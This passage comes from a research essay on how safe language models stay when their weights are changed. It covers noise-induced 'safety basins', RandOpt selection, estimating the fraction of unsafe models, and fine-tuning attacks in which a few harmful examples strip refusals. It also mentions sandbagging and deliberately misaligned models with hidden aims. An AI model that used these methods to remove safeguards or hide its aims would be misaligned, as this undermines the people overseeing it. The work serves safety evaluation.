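The curvature causes almost all of the damage, and does so equally in nearly every direction. Raising the noise by just 5 per cent, from 0.0039 to 0.0041, therefore turns a mostly safe population of models into a mostly unsafe one. The nearest unsafe model is about 0.1 away in every row, so the width of a safety basin does not show how far a directed search would have to go.

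### Unsafe or merely broken

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests is dangerous only if it can still carry them out. Peng and colleagues checked whether LLaMA2 stayed capable as they moved its weights along one random direction. Its text stayed fluent for α between about −0.4 and 0.4. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem and agreed to write a tutorial on creating and distributing computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it still refused to write the tutorial but failed to solve the arithmetic problem.

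A fluent reply can still be useless to a hacker. For example, the first step in the virus tutorial is to work out the needs of the people the reader is trying to help. A keyword search counts this reply as a successful attack, and so would any test that checks only whether the model refused.

Chen and colleagues found a much closer link between safety and ability. In their Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and models outside the basins lost all the abilities tested. Mistral's safety basin was much narrower than its general-knowledge basin. Over some range of distances, noise can therefore remove Mistral's refusals but leave its knowledge intact. For the other two models, this range is narrow or absent. As the noise grows, the share of neighbours that are both capable and compliant may rise and then fall, even though the attack success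 rate keeps rising.

A newer experiment found no flat region at the noise levels it tested. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, then sent the models harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard list. They scored the replies with a classifier that checks whether a reply carries out the request, a second classifier (Llama Guard 3) that checks whether it is unsafe, and the usual keyword search. The first three results columns below are attack success rates in per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

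| Model and noise level | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Keyword search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, 1 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, 1.5 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, none | 29.7 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, 2 | 24.9 | 39.0 | 39.9 | 22.1 |

Every measure rises for Llama, but the increase is 15 points with the keyword search and only 6 with the HarmBench classifier. For Qwen2 the two measures move in opposite directions. At the highest noise level it refuses less often but carries out fewer harmful requests, as one would expect of a model that is losing its abilities along with its refusals. Liu and colleagues also report an extreme case in which severe quantisation made Qwen2's output incoherent. Its attack success rate was 100 per cent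 by the keyword search and zero by the HarmBench classifier.

These results conflict less with the safety basin than they seem to. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit of their noise levels, and a literal σ of 1 would overwhelm a language model's weights, so their noise levels can't be compared with those of Chen and colleagues. Even the lowest level was strong enough to do damage, raising Llama's perplexity by a quarter. The requests were also harder to refuse. The attack success rate was 10.7 per cent here, compared with the 0.4 per cent that Peng and colleagues had measured for the same Llama model on AdvBench. The attack success rate stays flat until the noise is strong if every request has a large refusal margin, but even weak noise flips some responses if many margins are close to zero. The basin's shape therefore depends partly on the choice of requests.

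A hundred further steps of ordinary safety training helped somewhat, lowering Llama's HarmBench rate from 10.7 to 6.7 per cent without noise and from 16.7 to 12.0 per cent at the highest noise level in the table. Noise still added more than 5 points. Liu and colleagues then made ten small updates based on how the loss changed when they perturbed the four most sensitive layers. This reduced the rate under noise to 10.7 per cent, but the keyword measure rose slightly, from 14.7 to 15.6.

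### Neural thickets

Random noise can also improve a model, and in large models it does so far more often than the number of dimensions would suggest. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how many neighbours of a language model do better than the original on a given task. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = Pr[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where s is the score on the task and m is the required improvement. With "unsafe" in place of "better by m", this is the unsafe fraction.

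Gan and Isola perturbed Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.001. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of 500 perturbed models that matched or beat the original rose from 0 per cent for the smallest model to 64 per cent for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood full of better models a thicket.

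The 64 per cent of changes counted at m = 0 may include some that were not real improvements. The models drew their answers partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on two runs, and a change with no effect would match or beat the original about half the time. The density at m = 0 is mainly evidence that weak noise rarely harms large models, as the wide basins also suggest. The density also rises with model size when Gan and Isola require a gain of five points, which is better evidence of improvement.

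Most nearby models that improve on the original are specialists. Gan and Isola compared 500 perturbed models on seven tasks and found that a change that helps with one task often hurts another. The models' rankings on different tasks became less correlated as the original model got larger.

A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that thickets form because varied training puts different behaviours within reach of small random changes. They trained a simple network to continue curves such as waves, straight lines and sawtooths, then looked for neighbours that continued one particular straight line well. They found none around an untrained network. After training on many kinds of curve, some neighbours continued the line much better than the original network did. After training on straight lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect, which left little room for improvement.

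Given these findings, a behaviour's rarity should not be inferred from the number of dimensions alone, which does not appear in the flat-boundary formula. If a behaviour appears once the weights move 0.001 along one fixed direction, noise with σ = 0.001 produces it 16 per cent of the time, whether there are two dimensions or seven billion. The probability depends on how far the weights must move relative to the noise, and only an experiment can measure that for a given behaviour.

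The same warning applies to arguments, such as the one for the Scientist AI, that infer that the dangerous fraction is tiny because there are very many dimensions. Thickets don't refute that argument, because it concerns whole loss bands at initialisation rather than the surroundings of a trained model. But they show that a desired behaviour can be common even where a naive count of directions would imply that it is extremely rare.

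### Choosing the best of many draws

Gan and Isola turned thickets into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 random changes to the weights, at noise scales of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 models with the highest scores.
4. Let those 50 answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

RandOpt needs no gradients, and all 5,000 tests can run at once. With 50 votes per question, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 79.8 to 87.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 10.0 to 58.4 per cent on Countdown. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached 83.2 and 32.6 per cent, but with only one answer per question. An evolutionary method that also used 50 votes reached 87.9 per cent on GSM8K. RandOpt did not work on a small, older model with 0.1 billion weights or on models without prior training.

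Some of the gain comes only from better formatting. In a separate run on GSM8K that reached 86.7 per cent accuracy, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. According to a correction in the revised paper, the noise was not fully independent, because the code reused the same random numbers for weight matrices of the same shape. In a check on Countdown, fully independent noise gave 55.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.0 per cent for the original code.

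Gan and Isola also considered whether the noise had merely exposed abilities that the models were hiding. Earlier researchers had found that random weight changes can restore the performance of models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their results, because RandOpt also improved OLMo3-7B, a base model whose training data and methods are public and include no training to sandbag.

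RandOpt starts with undirected search, but the selection step adds direction. The chance that at least one of N draws has a property of probability p is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In 5,000 random draws, the chance of finding an outcome of probability p at least once is 63 per cent if p is one in 5,000 but 0.5 per cent if p is one in a million. Keeping the best of N draws is therefore likely to find outcomes whose probability is about 1/N or higher, but unlikely to find much rarer ones.

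Repeated selection makes the unsafe region much easier to reach. In the half-space example (σ = 0.011), a single random draw almost never reaches the unsafe region 0.1 away. Suppose instead that someone draws 5,000 models, keeps the one with the lowest refusal margin, draws the next 5,000 around it, and repeats. The best draw in each round moves about 0.04 towards the boundary, so three rounds, or 15,000 draws, are enough to cross it. This works only if the score measures partial progress. If every model refuses all the test requests, a pass-or-fail score is the same for all of them and can't guide the selection. The kept models also accumulate random changes in all the other directions, which in a real network could ruin the model before it crosses the boundary.

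Selection for a harmless goal could in principle favour unsafe models too, but a single round can increase the unsafe fraction only by a limited factor, a limit that ordinary training lacks. If 50 of 5,000 draws survive, the expected unsafe fraction among the survivors is at most 100 times the fraction among all the draws, even if every unsafe model gets a top score. An unsafe fraction of one in a billion could therefore rise to at most one in ten million.

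A high density of good models also doesn't guarantee that a search can identify them. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař tested this on Countdown with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study compared searches through an eight-dimensional space of weight changes with searches through smaller subspaces of it, giving both the same total number of test queries. Fixed smaller subspaces did better on two of four sets of Countdown problems and worse on the other two. Choosing models by their results on the final test questions gave better scores, but in practice the answers to those questions aren't available in advance. The neighbourhood thus contained better models than a selection procedure could reliably identify without those answers. A search for unsafe models faces the same difficulty if its safety score is noisy or covers only a few requests.

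### Counting unsafe neighbours

None of the tasks in *Neural Thickets* concerns safety. Gan and Isola suggest there may be thickets of personalities as well as of skills and answer formats, but they do not test this. The safety experiments do not quite measure a density. Peng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report attack success rates, which do not show what share of the perturbed models crosses a threshold of harm. The statistical test by Chen and colleagues does estimate a share of directions, but it counts those that leave the score unchanged.

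Researchers could measure the unsafe fraction directly with few new tools. They could test the 5,000 models from a RandOpt run on harmful requests and count how many exceed a chosen attack success rate at several noise scales. To separate dangerous models from broken ones, they would also have to test each model's abilities or keep only models within one loss band. If none of the 5,000 were unsafe, the unsafe fraction would be below about 0.06 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That bound would help estimate the effect of random faults, but it would be far from the fractions in the theoretical arguments.

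There is no strong reason to expect the density of unsafe models to match that of models that are better at mathematics. A model can gain five points in mathematics by changing a handful of answers, but it may take a larger change to make it stop refusing a wide range of requests. But pretraining on varied text also teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious, and the experiment with curves suggests that small random changes can bring out behaviours from earlier training.

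### Noise in the weights and in the activations

Safety involves more than refusals, and adding random noise to a model's weights might also reveal whether it has hidden aims. EleutherAI tested its local-volume software, Tyche, on deliberately misaligned models from the POSER benchmark, with poor results. It also compared weight noise with the benchmark's best method.

That method adds noise to the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes a prompt. The researchers take a random vector, add growing multiples of it at layer 15, and measure how much the model's output probabilities change.

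Unlike weight noise, activation noise distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones. At large multiples, about 14 and above, the misaligned models' outputs changed more. EleutherAI then measured the change in outputs the same way for both methods and restricted the weight noise to layer 15, but the two methods still gave different results.

EleutherAI found the disagreement surprising and did not establish its cause. The strength of the disruption may be one factor. The activation test worked only when the noise was large, whereas the weight test stopped as soon as the outputs had shifted by a small amount, so it could have missed a difference that appears only under heavy disruption.

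## Measuring the unsafe fraction at fixed loss

Keeping only the random draws whose loss stays in a narrow band removes most of the broken models that plain noise produces. It also fits the Scientist AI argument better, which compares models with similar loss. A small experiment in 2026 did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in about an hour on a single T4 GPU.

### No unsafe models among 117

The experimenter stored the model in 4-bit precision and attached rank-8 LoRA matrices containing 6,815,744 numbers, all set to zero, then drew 30 random settings of these numbers at each of six noise scales. A draw was in the band if its loss on 48 fixed chunks of Wikipedia text was within 0.05 nats (about 2 per cent) of the original model's loss. For each model in the band, the experimenter computed the refusal margin over 12 AdvBench prompts and counted the model as unsafe if the margin was zero or lower.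 The original model's margin was 2.05.

| Noise scale σ | Typical length of the change | Models in the band | Average margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 28.7 | 30 of 30 | 2.03 | 1.59 |
| 0.012 | 31.3 | 30 of 30 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| 0.013 | 33.9 | 30 of 30 | 1.97 | 1.15 |
| 0.014 | 36.5 | 18 of 30 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.015 | 39.2 | 9 of 30 | 1.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.016 | 41.8 | 0 of 30 | – | – |

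None of the 117 accepted models was unsafe, so the unsafe fraction is below 3.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even the model with the lowest margin, 0.98, made a refusal about 2.7 times as probable as a compliant opening on a typical prompt, compared with nearly eight times for the original model.

The 3.2 per cent bound pools five neighbourhoods. At σ = 0.015 only nine models were accepted. None was unsafe, but that is compatible with an unsafe fraction of up to 28 per cent. The margins give a rough estimate of the true fraction. If they are normally distributed, the lowest of nine is usually about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so their standard deviation at this scale would be about 0.6. Roughly one accepted model in a thousand would then have a margin below zero. The same calculation at σ = 0.011 gives less than one in 10²⁰. Neither estimate is reliable, because each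 relies on a single lowest value, but they suggest that the unsafe fraction may change by many orders of magnitude within the range of the experiment.

Finding no unsafe models was likely anyway, because in the half-space example random steps of this length almost never reach a boundary 0.1 away. It is also weak evidence that unsafe models are extremely rare. If one accepted model in 200 were unsafe, a sample of 117 would still contain none more than half the time.

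The lengths in the table measure changes to the two LoRA factors, not to the model's weights. The number of LoRA parameters matches adapters on the four attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. If the adapters are there, the model's weights moved by about 12 at σ = 0.011 and 23 at σ = 0.015, before any scaling constant the LoRA software applies to the product of the factors.

As a check, the experimenter ran the model with the lowest margin on all 12 prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and it refused every time. But chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so even rare answers eventually appear. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them when it always chose the most probable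 token, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 random attempts. If a single harmful answer in 10,000 attempts makes a model unsafe, the model at the centre of the band is already unsafe.

### A flat direction towards weaker refusals

The experimenter also tested whether moving towards weaker refusals raises the loss more than random changes do. Along the straight line from the original model to the accepted model with the lowest margin, the loss rose 0.73 times as much as it did on average for random changes at the same noise scale (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 0.78).

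That interval shows that the direction is flatter than the average random direction, but not that it is unusual, since two of 30 random directions were at least as flat. Selection probably explains part of the result. At σ = 0.015, 21 of the 30 draws fell outside the band, so any model that stayed inside it probably lies in a flatter direction than most. If about nine random directions in 30 pass the loss test, an accepted model has roughly a one-in-three chance of being among the three flattest, even if flatness has nothing to do with refusals.

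The pattern did not clearly hold across the other models. The quarter with the lowest margins had a median ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.95 for the rest. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

If models with weaker refusals generally lie in flatter directions, they would occupy more of the band than a symmetrical shape would imply. Remark B.4 in the Scientist AI paper describes this weakness in the argument. A difference of 27 per cent would not defeat the argument. In the worked example with 100 harmful directions among a million, it would raise the bound on the dangerous fraction from about 10⁻²⁰⁶⁰ to about 10⁻¹⁴⁸⁰. The difference could matter more in later training, because the ordinary loss would do less to counteract any signal that favoured compliance.

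The experiment covers one model, one LoRA subspace and one band width. A wider band would admit larger changes, which might remove refusals. Twelve prompts are a poor test for harm that develops over many conversations, and averaging over them can hide a prompt on which the model has become more likely to comply than refuse. The loss was measured on Wikipedia text, so weakening refusals raised it only if the model also became worse at predicting that text. The experimenter did not run a directed search at the same distances, so the results don't show how close the nearest unsafe model was. They also describe the surroundings of one trained model, whereas R_shell concerns randomly initialised networks.

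### What a count of zero can show

If a fraction p of a population is unsafe, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a fraction p of models is unsafe, the chance that n independent draws are all safe falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the unsafe fraction is below p therefore takes about 3/p draws, all of them safe. A bound of 1 per cent takes 300 draws, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ takes three million. At 117 accepted models an hour, three million draws would take almost three years on the same processor, but a laboratory with thousands of processors could finish in a day or less.

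Counting unsafe models in a sample could not confirm an unsafe fraction as small as the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the chatbot example. Suppose a billion models had been tested every second since the Big Bang for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If none were unsafe, the upper bound on the unsafe fraction would still be about 10⁻¹⁰⁶.

Errors in the safety test become a problem much sooner. If the test wrongly flags one safe model in 100,000, three million draws produce about 30 false alarms, and someone has to investigate them all. If the test misses half of the unsafe models, the true bound is twice as high.

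*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) calls the general task low-probability estimation, and notes that counting how often an event occurs in random samples can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the count is almost always zero for both. Better methods draw samples differently, or use more information from each sample than whether the event occurred.

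### Langevin sampling

At σ = 0.016, all 30 draws in the experiment fell outside the band. Langevin sampling, the noisy gradient descent that Bengio and colleagues suggest, can explore low-loss models where plain noise rarely finds any. Each step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (ε/2) · [ nβ ∇L(θ(t)) + γ(θ(t) − θ*) ] + √ε · ξ.

Here θ* is the original model, ε is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise drawn afresh at each step. The gradient term pulls the weights towards low loss, with strength nβ, and the γ term pulls them back towards θ*. With small enough steps and enough time, the chain should sample weights θ with probability density proportional to exp(−nβL(θ) − γ‖θ − θ*‖²/2).

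In practice, there is little assurance that the sampler converges. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and that even multi-layer linear networks violate this assumption. They therefore tested samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where theory gives the exact rate at which the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks as the allowed loss falls. A sampler that adjusts the step size for each weight recovered this rate best. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, developed samplers for gradients with occasional extreme errors and used them to fine-tune language models.

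Researchers have already applied Langevin sampling to large models for other purposes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses samples from around a trained model to detect anomalies. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled around a reward model, which scores chatbot answers, with nine billion weights. They measured how the loss on each training example varied with the losses on a benchmark across the samples. These covariances predict how giving an example more weight in training would change the benchmark results. Retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy by 14.2 points on questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. The same calculation, with the refusal margin in place of the benchmark loss, could estimate which training examples would weaken refusals, and so provide some evidence about enrichment.

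A chain can also leave the region it is supposed to sample. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested Langevin chains on the billion-weight language model Pythia-1B, using a bracket-matching task. It defined a region in which the model's predictions on the task stay almost unchanged. Under standard settings, none of 48 chains ended inside this region, and the weights typically moved by three to seven times their usual size. When the pull back to θ* was strong enough to keep all 48 chains inside, it made the loss gradient negligible and left little more than ordinary Gaussian noise.

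Ji and colleagues concluded that the sampler has to enforce the region directly. One of their methods, a Metropolis sampler, can be adapted to a loss band. Let u be the current change to the weights, and propose

u′ = √(1 − a²) · u + a · σ · ξ,

where a, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the move. If the loss at u′ is in the band, the chain moves there. Otherwise it stays at u and counts that model again. In the long run this samples Gaussian noise of scale σ restricted to the band, which is the population that the experiment drew from. Small moves can keep the chain in the band at noise scales where nearly every fresh draw would miss. But successive models resemble each other, so bounding a small p takes even more than 3/p of them.

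### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting reaches rare events by breaking them into a series of more common ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe an adaptive version. For the refusal margin in a loss band, it would work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 models in the band and measure their margins.
2. Keep the 100 with the lowest margins, and set the highest margin among them as the new limit.
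3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 models again.
4. Move each copy at random many times, rejecting any move that leaves the band or exceeds the limit.
5. Repeat until the limit reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so an unsafe fraction of 10⁻²⁰ would take 20 rounds. With 50 moves per copy, that is about a million tests, compared with 3 × 10²⁰ for a plain count. A fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would take about a billion tests. If the moves made the copies independent, the random error would be about a factor of 1.5 for the first fraction and six orders of magnitude for the second, which is small compared with the 20,000 orders of magnitude being estimated.

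Splitting can therefore estimate such fractions, but it can't certify them. It follows falling margins, so it can miss a separate group of unsafe models whose neighbours all refuse by a wide margin. It also needs a score that shows partial progress, and a hidden aim might not affect any available score until the model acts on it.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to activations in transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often random inputs make a chosen token the model's top prediction, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They checked these estimates against counts from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would contain only about four hits at a probability of 10⁻⁹. Methods that search for suitable input texts often found none and so estimated the probability as zero. An older method recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, and its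 overestimates were largest for the smallest probabilities. Splitting was less biased overall, but its estimates were sometimes far too low because its model of typical activations was wrong.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied a related method to text. At several points during writing, their method groups the model's unfinished answers and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It weights the answers so that the estimate is correct on average for any grouping. For one prompt, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best grouping needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling for the same accuracy. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was worse than direct sampling, because an early passage often gives no sign of what will follow.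 A refusal margin could mislead a search through weights in the same way if small early drops in the margin don't lead towards unsafe models.

Both studies keep the weights fixed and vary the text or the activations. Adapting splitting to weights would take a lot of compute, because every move requires a new test of the whole model, but the experiment on Llama shows that one test can take little compute.

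### Sampling where unsafe models are common

Importance sampling draws from a distribution q in which the rare event is common. To correct for the change from the original distribution p₀, it weights each unsafe draw δ by p₀(δ)/q(δ). Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They made refusals less likely by adding a vector to the model's activations, then sampled answers from the altered model and reweighted them by their probability under the original. Their estimates matched direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

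For weights, one could find an unsafe model by fine-tuning and centre the noise on it. In the half-space example, centring the noise on the nearest boundary point makes half of all draws unsafe. A thousand such draws would be enough to estimate the unsafe fraction of 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to within about 10 per cent. To measure the fraction at fixed loss, one would count only the draws in the loss band and divide by the share of ordinary draws that fall in it.

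This estimate mostly covers unsafe models near the one that fine-tuning found. If there were millions of other unsafe directions, the shifted noise would almost never reach them, and the estimate would usually be far too low. It could still be correct on average, because a very rare draw with an enormous weight would make up the difference. Scherlis and Belrose, who faced the same problem when they estimated the volume around a trained network, note that this kind of method rarely gives a large overestimate, since an average of non-negative numbers can't often be far above its expected value. The usual error is therefore to underestimate the unsafe fraction, which understates the danger.

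### Predicting unsafe models from gradients and curvature

A different approach is to look for features that could bias training towards unsafe models, even by accident. Researchers could record the gradient, the curvature and the errors on individual passages for each model in a band, then train a classifier on half the models and test whether it can predict which of the others are unsafe. They should compare only models drawn at the same noise scale, because larger changes tend to affect both the loss and the margin.

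The Llama experiment contains a simple test of this kind, which uses low margins in place of unsafe behaviour and the rise in loss as the only feature. Its result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59, if the significance test was two-sided. With 117 models, an AUROC that close to 0.5 could easily be due to chance. About 400 models would usually be enough to detect a real effect of that size.

In a related test, Ji and colleagues ranked 144 components of Pythia-1B by how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in each component's weights, and compared this with how much the predictions changed when they removed the component. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial bracket sequences but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. A link between curvature and refusals might depend just as strongly on the prompts, so a classifier would need testing on several kinds of harmful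 request. The classifier would also need examples of unsafe models. Plain sampling found none in the band, but splitting could supply them if it worked on weights.

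## What directed search finds at the same distance

Random changes can move a chat model's weights a long way without removing its refusals, but training on a few examples removes them quickly. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They sent it 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of replies rated 5 rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples and five gradient steps raised the share from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3 per cent.

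Another set of ten examples contained nothing explicitly harmful, and none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged it. Fine-tuning on it still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3 per cent. A developer who sells fine-tuning therefore can't rely only on screening the data.

### Newer models

These results are old, but newer open-weight models are no harder to corrupt. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 models with up to eight billion weights. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost at most a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing a reply is. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, including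 five that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks.

Preliminary tests found no evidence that larger models are safer. Under one type of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.83. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. Chen and colleagues had inferred from large models' wider basins that they resist fine-tuning better, but this doesn't seem to hold for deliberate attacks.

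Models differ in how much effort an attack takes. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried six fine-tuning methods on four chat models. Thirteen examples were enough to make Llama-3.1, GLM-4 and Mistral much less safe, while only one of the six methods worked on Gemma-2. The models mostly kept their abilities. Their average score on four general tests was 74.7 before the attacks and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterwards, depending on the method.

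### Search cost and distance

The numbers of examples, gradient steps and trial runs measure how much work it takes to find an unsafe model, not how far away it is in parameter space. One long step can go farther than a hundred short ones, and a nearby model can be hard to find if no training signal leads to it.

Training settings sometimes give a rough limit on how far training can have moved a model's weights. The optimiser that Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2 restricts how far each weight can move in one step. With their settings, five steps can't have moved the model's 6.7 billion weights a combined distance of more than about 20. Random steps of about 84 leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, unchanged.

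Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 26 between the Qwen2.5-7B chat model and its base version, which has not had the chat model's training. If the base model counts as unsafe, the nearest unsafe model is at most 26 away, less than a third of the length of the harmless random steps. Whether it counts as unsafe depends on the test, because base models often follow instructions badly and so give poor answers to harmful requests.

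Fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the model by 0.071, which would lower this limit by a factor of more than 300 if the resulting model is unsafe. Chen and colleagues don't give an attack success rate for that model. It lies well inside the basin, but it could still be unsafe because the basin's radius describes random directions.

Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B-chat for five passes over 100 harmful examples, saved the weights after each pass, and projected them onto the line from the original model to the final one. Each pass took the model farther from its starting point, and by the end it had left the basin and answered 95.4 per cent of 520 harmful requests. When they mixed in 100 safe examples and trained until the model converged, it stayed in the basin and answered only 0.2 per cent. An attacker has no reason to add safe examples, but the developer of a fine-tuning service could.

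The paper that introduced VISAGE, a score of how safe a model stays under random weight changes, also suggests that the score predicts how well a model withstands harmful fine-tuning. The evidence is thin. LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, but after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 answered 85.2 per cent of harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2 per cent. The clear difference under random changes became small under directed search, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

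### Directions of equal length

Chen and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B the same distance along several directions. To find the worst direction, they used gradients to search for the change that raised the loss most, rescaling it to the chosen distance after every step. For fine-tuning directions, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and stretched the difference to the same length.

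| Direction | Effect on refusals | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Intact within the basin | Intact within the basin |
| Official update of the model | Much like random | Much like random |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Lost sooner than with random changes | Lost sooner than with random changes |
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | Lost quickly | Close to random |
| Worst direction | Lost at the smallest step shown | Lost at the smallest step shown |

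The fine-tuning directions do more damage than the random directions and less than the worst one, and their order depends on the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues chose the official update as an example of training on data similar to the original. Alpaca differs more from that data, and its direction does more damage. Everything fails at the smallest step along the worst direction, so the edge is closer than that step, but the graph doesn't show how close.

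The graph in their paper shows that after harmful fine-tuning, the model quickly learns to open with a compliant phrase, but its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stay about the same. The fine-tuning direction is therefore close to the worst one for refusals, but close to a random one for everything else. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says that harmful fine-tuning follows nearly the worst direction and so rapidly degrades the model's capabilities.

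This matters for the distance claim. Let C be the set of models that keep most of the original's abilities. A search that only raises the loss finds the nearest model outside C, which may be useless to an attacker. The distance that matters for misuse is

dist(θ, U ∩ C) ≥ dist(θ, U).

Requiring the unsafe model to be capable can lengthen the shortest route but never shorten it. Hossain and colleagues impose this requirement by limiting how much ability the model can lose. When they removed the limit and fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for the greatest possible harmfulness score, its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59 to 18 per cent. The model still scored as very harmful, although it would have been much less help to anyone planning harm.

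Stretching the fine-tuning directions also puts many of the models on the graph far beyond the point where training stopped, so no training run produced them. A better measurement would fix a short length, search for the change of that length that removes the most refusals without losing ability, and repeat this at several lengths.

In Chen and colleagues' small model with 127 million weights, random changes about 394 long raised the loss on the original kind of text from 3.05 to 7.41. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, raised it to 8.53 with a change only 3.9 long, by the units in their table. The trained direction therefore did more damage at about a hundredth of the length. This counts against their argument that ordinary fine-tuning should harm existing abilities less than random noise does, at least if the two changes are equally long.

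### Is the safety basin narrow?

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safe region is long and thin. The researchers defined the alignment direction as the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of its base model, and measured how far the weights could move, in relative units, before safety failed.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along a harmful direction | Ratio |
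|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful directions come from fine-tuning on harmful data, so the table supports the finding that directed changes can remove safety over short distances. It also shows why distance and search difficulty should be measured separately. Of the three models, Gemma-2 tolerates the smallest harmful change, but a model from the same family was the hardest to corrupt in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The two studies used different attacks, so this is only weak evidence that a nearby unsafe model can be hard to find.

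The basin can't be wide both ways along the alignment direction, because moving backwards by the full length of that direction returns the model to its base version, which lacks the safety training. For Qwen2.5-7B that length is 26, much shorter than the random steps that leave its refusals intact.

Yang and colleagues go further and claim that changes perpendicular to the alignment direction are dangerous in general. Their evidence is the cosine between each update and the alignment direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine averaged 0.00063 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. They conclude that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular.

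That conclusion fails against the value expected by chance. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has an average size of

√(2/(πn)),

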